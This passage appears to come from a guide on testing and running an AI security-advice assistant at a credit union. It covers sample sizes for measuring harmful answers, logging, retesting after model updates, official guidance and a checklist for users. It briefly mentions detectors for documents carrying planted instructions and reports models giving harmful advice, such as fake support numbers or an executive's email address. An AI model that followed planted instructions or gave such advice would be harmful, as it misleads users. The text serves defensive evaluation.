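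Giri and colleagues report a real example of this problem. On a set of general questions, their detector caught all 15 documents that contained a planted instruction, but the 95% range for its true success rate was 79.6% to 100%. It caught none of the 15 documents in which someone had swapped a name or number, with a range of 0% to 20.4%.

To keep the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 1%, the credit union needs 299 trials if it finds no harmful answers, 473 if it finds one and 628 if it finds two. It shouldn't simply repeat the test until it finds none. An assistant that gives harmful answers exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without one, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Testing again is reasonable after a real fix, ideally with new questions.

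If markers find no harmful answers in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 1%. If they miss one harmful answer in five, that limit rises to about 1.25%.

Repeating a question is a different kind of test, because a model's answers vary. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous reply to one question once in every 50 runs on average. Ten runs will miss it 0.98¹⁰ = 82% of the time, and 50 runs will miss it 36% of the time. The credit union needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many repeats makes sense for the few questions where a mistake would be worst, such as those about ransomware.

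Repeating questions can't replace testing different ones. Suppose the assistant always gives a harmful answer to 2% of the questions that members ask. If the credit union tests 300 different questions, it will almost certainly include at least one of these. If it tests 30 questions ten times each, it also gets 300 answers, but it has a 55% chance of missing all the bad questions. There is evidence that some questions consistently cause trouble, since each of the 18 models in HelpBench averaged below 65% on the same 7% of questions, or about 30 of the 450.

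Telling whether an update has made an assistant worse is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, the credit union would need about 2,300 answers from each version. Few organisations will pay for that many. A cheaper method is to give both versions the same questions and have someone read every pair where one answer passed and the other failed.

The credit union should decide what rate of harmful answers it will accept before it sees any results. Twenty a month might be tolerable if they are about app menus but not the fraud line, so it may want different limits for different rows of the sorting table.

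### Running the assistant

Every answer that could go out of date should include the date of its source and the software version it applies to. In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that cut the deadline for patching the highest-risk flaws to three days, according to Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). CISA's directives bind US federal agencies, but other organisations often copy them. An assistant using a document saved in May would give an outdated deadline, and the user could tell only from the date on the source. If an administrator asks about a server without naming the version, the assistant should ask for it or look it up.

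The credit union should keep a log of each question and answer, with the date, the model version and the documents the model used. Suppose an employee notices that the assistant's answers have listed the fraud line as open all night, when it closes at ten. The credit union can use the log to find the members who got that answer and write to them, instead of only correcting future answers.

The log is sensitive because people paste in passwords, and some will describe a violent partner. Few employees should be able to read it, and the credit union should delete entries after a fixed period. If an outside company runs the model, the credit union also needs to know how long that company keeps the questions and whether it uses them to train models.

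The whole test should be repeated after every change to the model, the instructions or the document collection, because newer models can do worse. In HelpBench, Grok 4's answers contained 89% of the facts that the experts wanted, while its successor, Grok 4.20, included only 79%. The share of listed errors that appeared in the answers rose from 9% to 13%. Qwen 3.6 Plus, however, scored 16 points higher than Qwen 3.

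Instructions that work for one model may also fail with another. For example, the response policy that helped GPT-5.2 slightly led Claude to break far more rules. Barbieri and colleagues repeated the Claude test three times and got rates between 87.0% and 87.5%, so chance doesn't explain the result. Filters need adjusting for each model too. Giri and colleagues' detector gave lower trust scores to correct answers that began with phrases such as "Based on the provided context", so a cut-off that suits one model's style can reject another's good answers.

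Some providers change the model behind a product name without the customer doing anything. The credit union should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the provider withdraws it.

Format checks, rule checkers for response plans and filters for planted documents can run on live answers, but each catches only the errors it was built for. Barbieri and colleagues chose to enforce their rules with an ordinary program rather than a second language model, partly because the program records which rule it applied.

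Members and staff need an easy way to report a bad answer, such as a button beside it. The report should go to someone with the authority to switch off a whole topic the same day. Because the log contains the exact answer, nobody has to reproduce the mistake before acting on it. OpenAI closed the report about fake support numbers because it could not reproduce the problem. Each confirmed error should go into the test set.

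### Official guidance and providers' terms

NIST's most relevant document is a draft guide from August 2026 on using AI to compare an organisation's security with the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's list of security goals. NIST (2026) advises that qualified staff always review the AI's output before the organisation uses it in a decision. Users are responsible for checking the inputs, assumptions and results. NIST also warns that results can change over time, and recommends confirming that reference documents are the latest published versions.

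The guide's sample prompts are worth copying because they instruct the model to use only the attached documents, state plainly when those documents don't cover a point, and finish with a list of assumptions and gaps in the evidence. NIST also suggests comparing the results of several AI tools, which is mainly useful when they disagree.

NIST is still working on broader guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and lists the comments on the draft as under review.

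The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote its guidance on AI for defence with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Australia. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), calls human oversight essential and says basic security measures remain the most important. The Australian edition, ACSC's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), lists security questions to ask AI vendors. The UK centre has also warned organisations against rushing to use AI to search for vulnerabilities. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the centre wants them to ask first what they are trying to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it.

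CISA (2024) backed earlier guidance for users of AI systems, which lists hallucinations and data poisoning among the threats. Its strongest warning is about industrial equipment, such as power plant controls. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that CISA and its partners urge caution about letting language models lead safety decisions there, because the models are unpredictable and hard to explain. They also want staff trained not to rely too much on AI.

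Most of this advice depends on a qualified person reviewing the answers, and many small firms don't employ one. TechInformed reports that, according to NIST, outsourcing security is especially common among small businesses. For such a firm, the reviewer is its IT contractor, and the contract should cover how quickly the contractor will answer questions about the assistant's suggestions.

Chatbot providers make users responsible for checking answers. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI told people not to treat answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic told consumers not to rely on answers without independently confirming their accuracy. Companies revise these terms often, so the current wording may differ. The advice is sensible, but people who could confirm every answer would seldom need to ask, and the advice doesn't help users choose which answers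 to check.

An organisation that offers its own assistant may find it harder to pass on responsibility for the answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. The ruling isn't binding elsewhere, but the credit union should assume that its members will hold it to what its assistant tells them.

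### Whether everyone should have access

Some people think chatbots should answer security questions from anyone, because most people have no expert to ask. For example, very few clinics help abuse survivors with technology, and many web pages on security contain no usable advice or are hard to understand. Meiklejohn and colleagues found many faults in the chatbots they tested, but still argue that models could become a source of personal advice for many people. Published guides, by contrast, have to reduce their advice to short lists for a general audience.

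The main objection is that nobody else sees the answer, so nobody else can correct it. A model can also give the same bad advice to everyone who asks, whereas a bad forum reply misleads only the people who read that thread. All 18 models did badly on some HelpBench questions, which suggests that switching to another chatbot often won't help.

Some advice also stops working when many people follow it. One model in HelpBench gave a locked-out user the name and email address of the platform's "VP of Global Operations". Emailing the executive might work once, but not if thousands of users do it.

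The argument for public correction is stronger than the evidence for it. Anyone can correct a reply on Reddit, but the HelpBench experts rarely used the advice there. Counting how often later replies fix earlier mistakes would help settle the dispute.

Scale can also help, because a provider that fixes a fault in its model fixes it for everyone who asks afterwards, whereas a wrong forum post may stay online for years. But the provider has to learn of the fault first, and people who receive bad security advice often never find out that it was bad.

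The case for open access seems much stronger for most questions in the first rows of the sorting table. A person who asks what two-factor authentication does will probably get a good answer, and a mistake would do little harm. The objections are most serious for questions like the one about the tracker, where the models do badly and the harm may be permanent. Refusing to answer such questions isn't safe either, because the person may go to a forum or remove the tracker without advice. The chatbot should give the warning and a hotline number, then help with what the person decides to do.

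### A routine for an ordinary user

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* recommends treating a chatbot's answer like other advice from the internet, as a starting point to check before acting. In practice, that could mean the following:

1. Describe the device, the app and its version, what happened and what you have already tried. Leave out passwords, login codes and card numbers.
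2. If someone close to you might be monitoring your phone or accounts, use a device they have never had access to, and call a domestic violence hotline before you change anything.
3. Ask the chatbot for its source and the date. Open the page, and check that it belongs to the company that makes the product.
4. Ask yourself whether you could reverse the step if it turned out to be wrong. If you could do so easily, as with most privacy settings, go ahead and try it.
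5. Before you send money, enter a password, install something, delete files or turn off a protection, check with someone other than the chatbot. Use a phone number, bookmark or app that you had before the problem started.
6. If the chatbot calls a message a scam, stop. If it calls the message safe, do the check in step 5 anyway.
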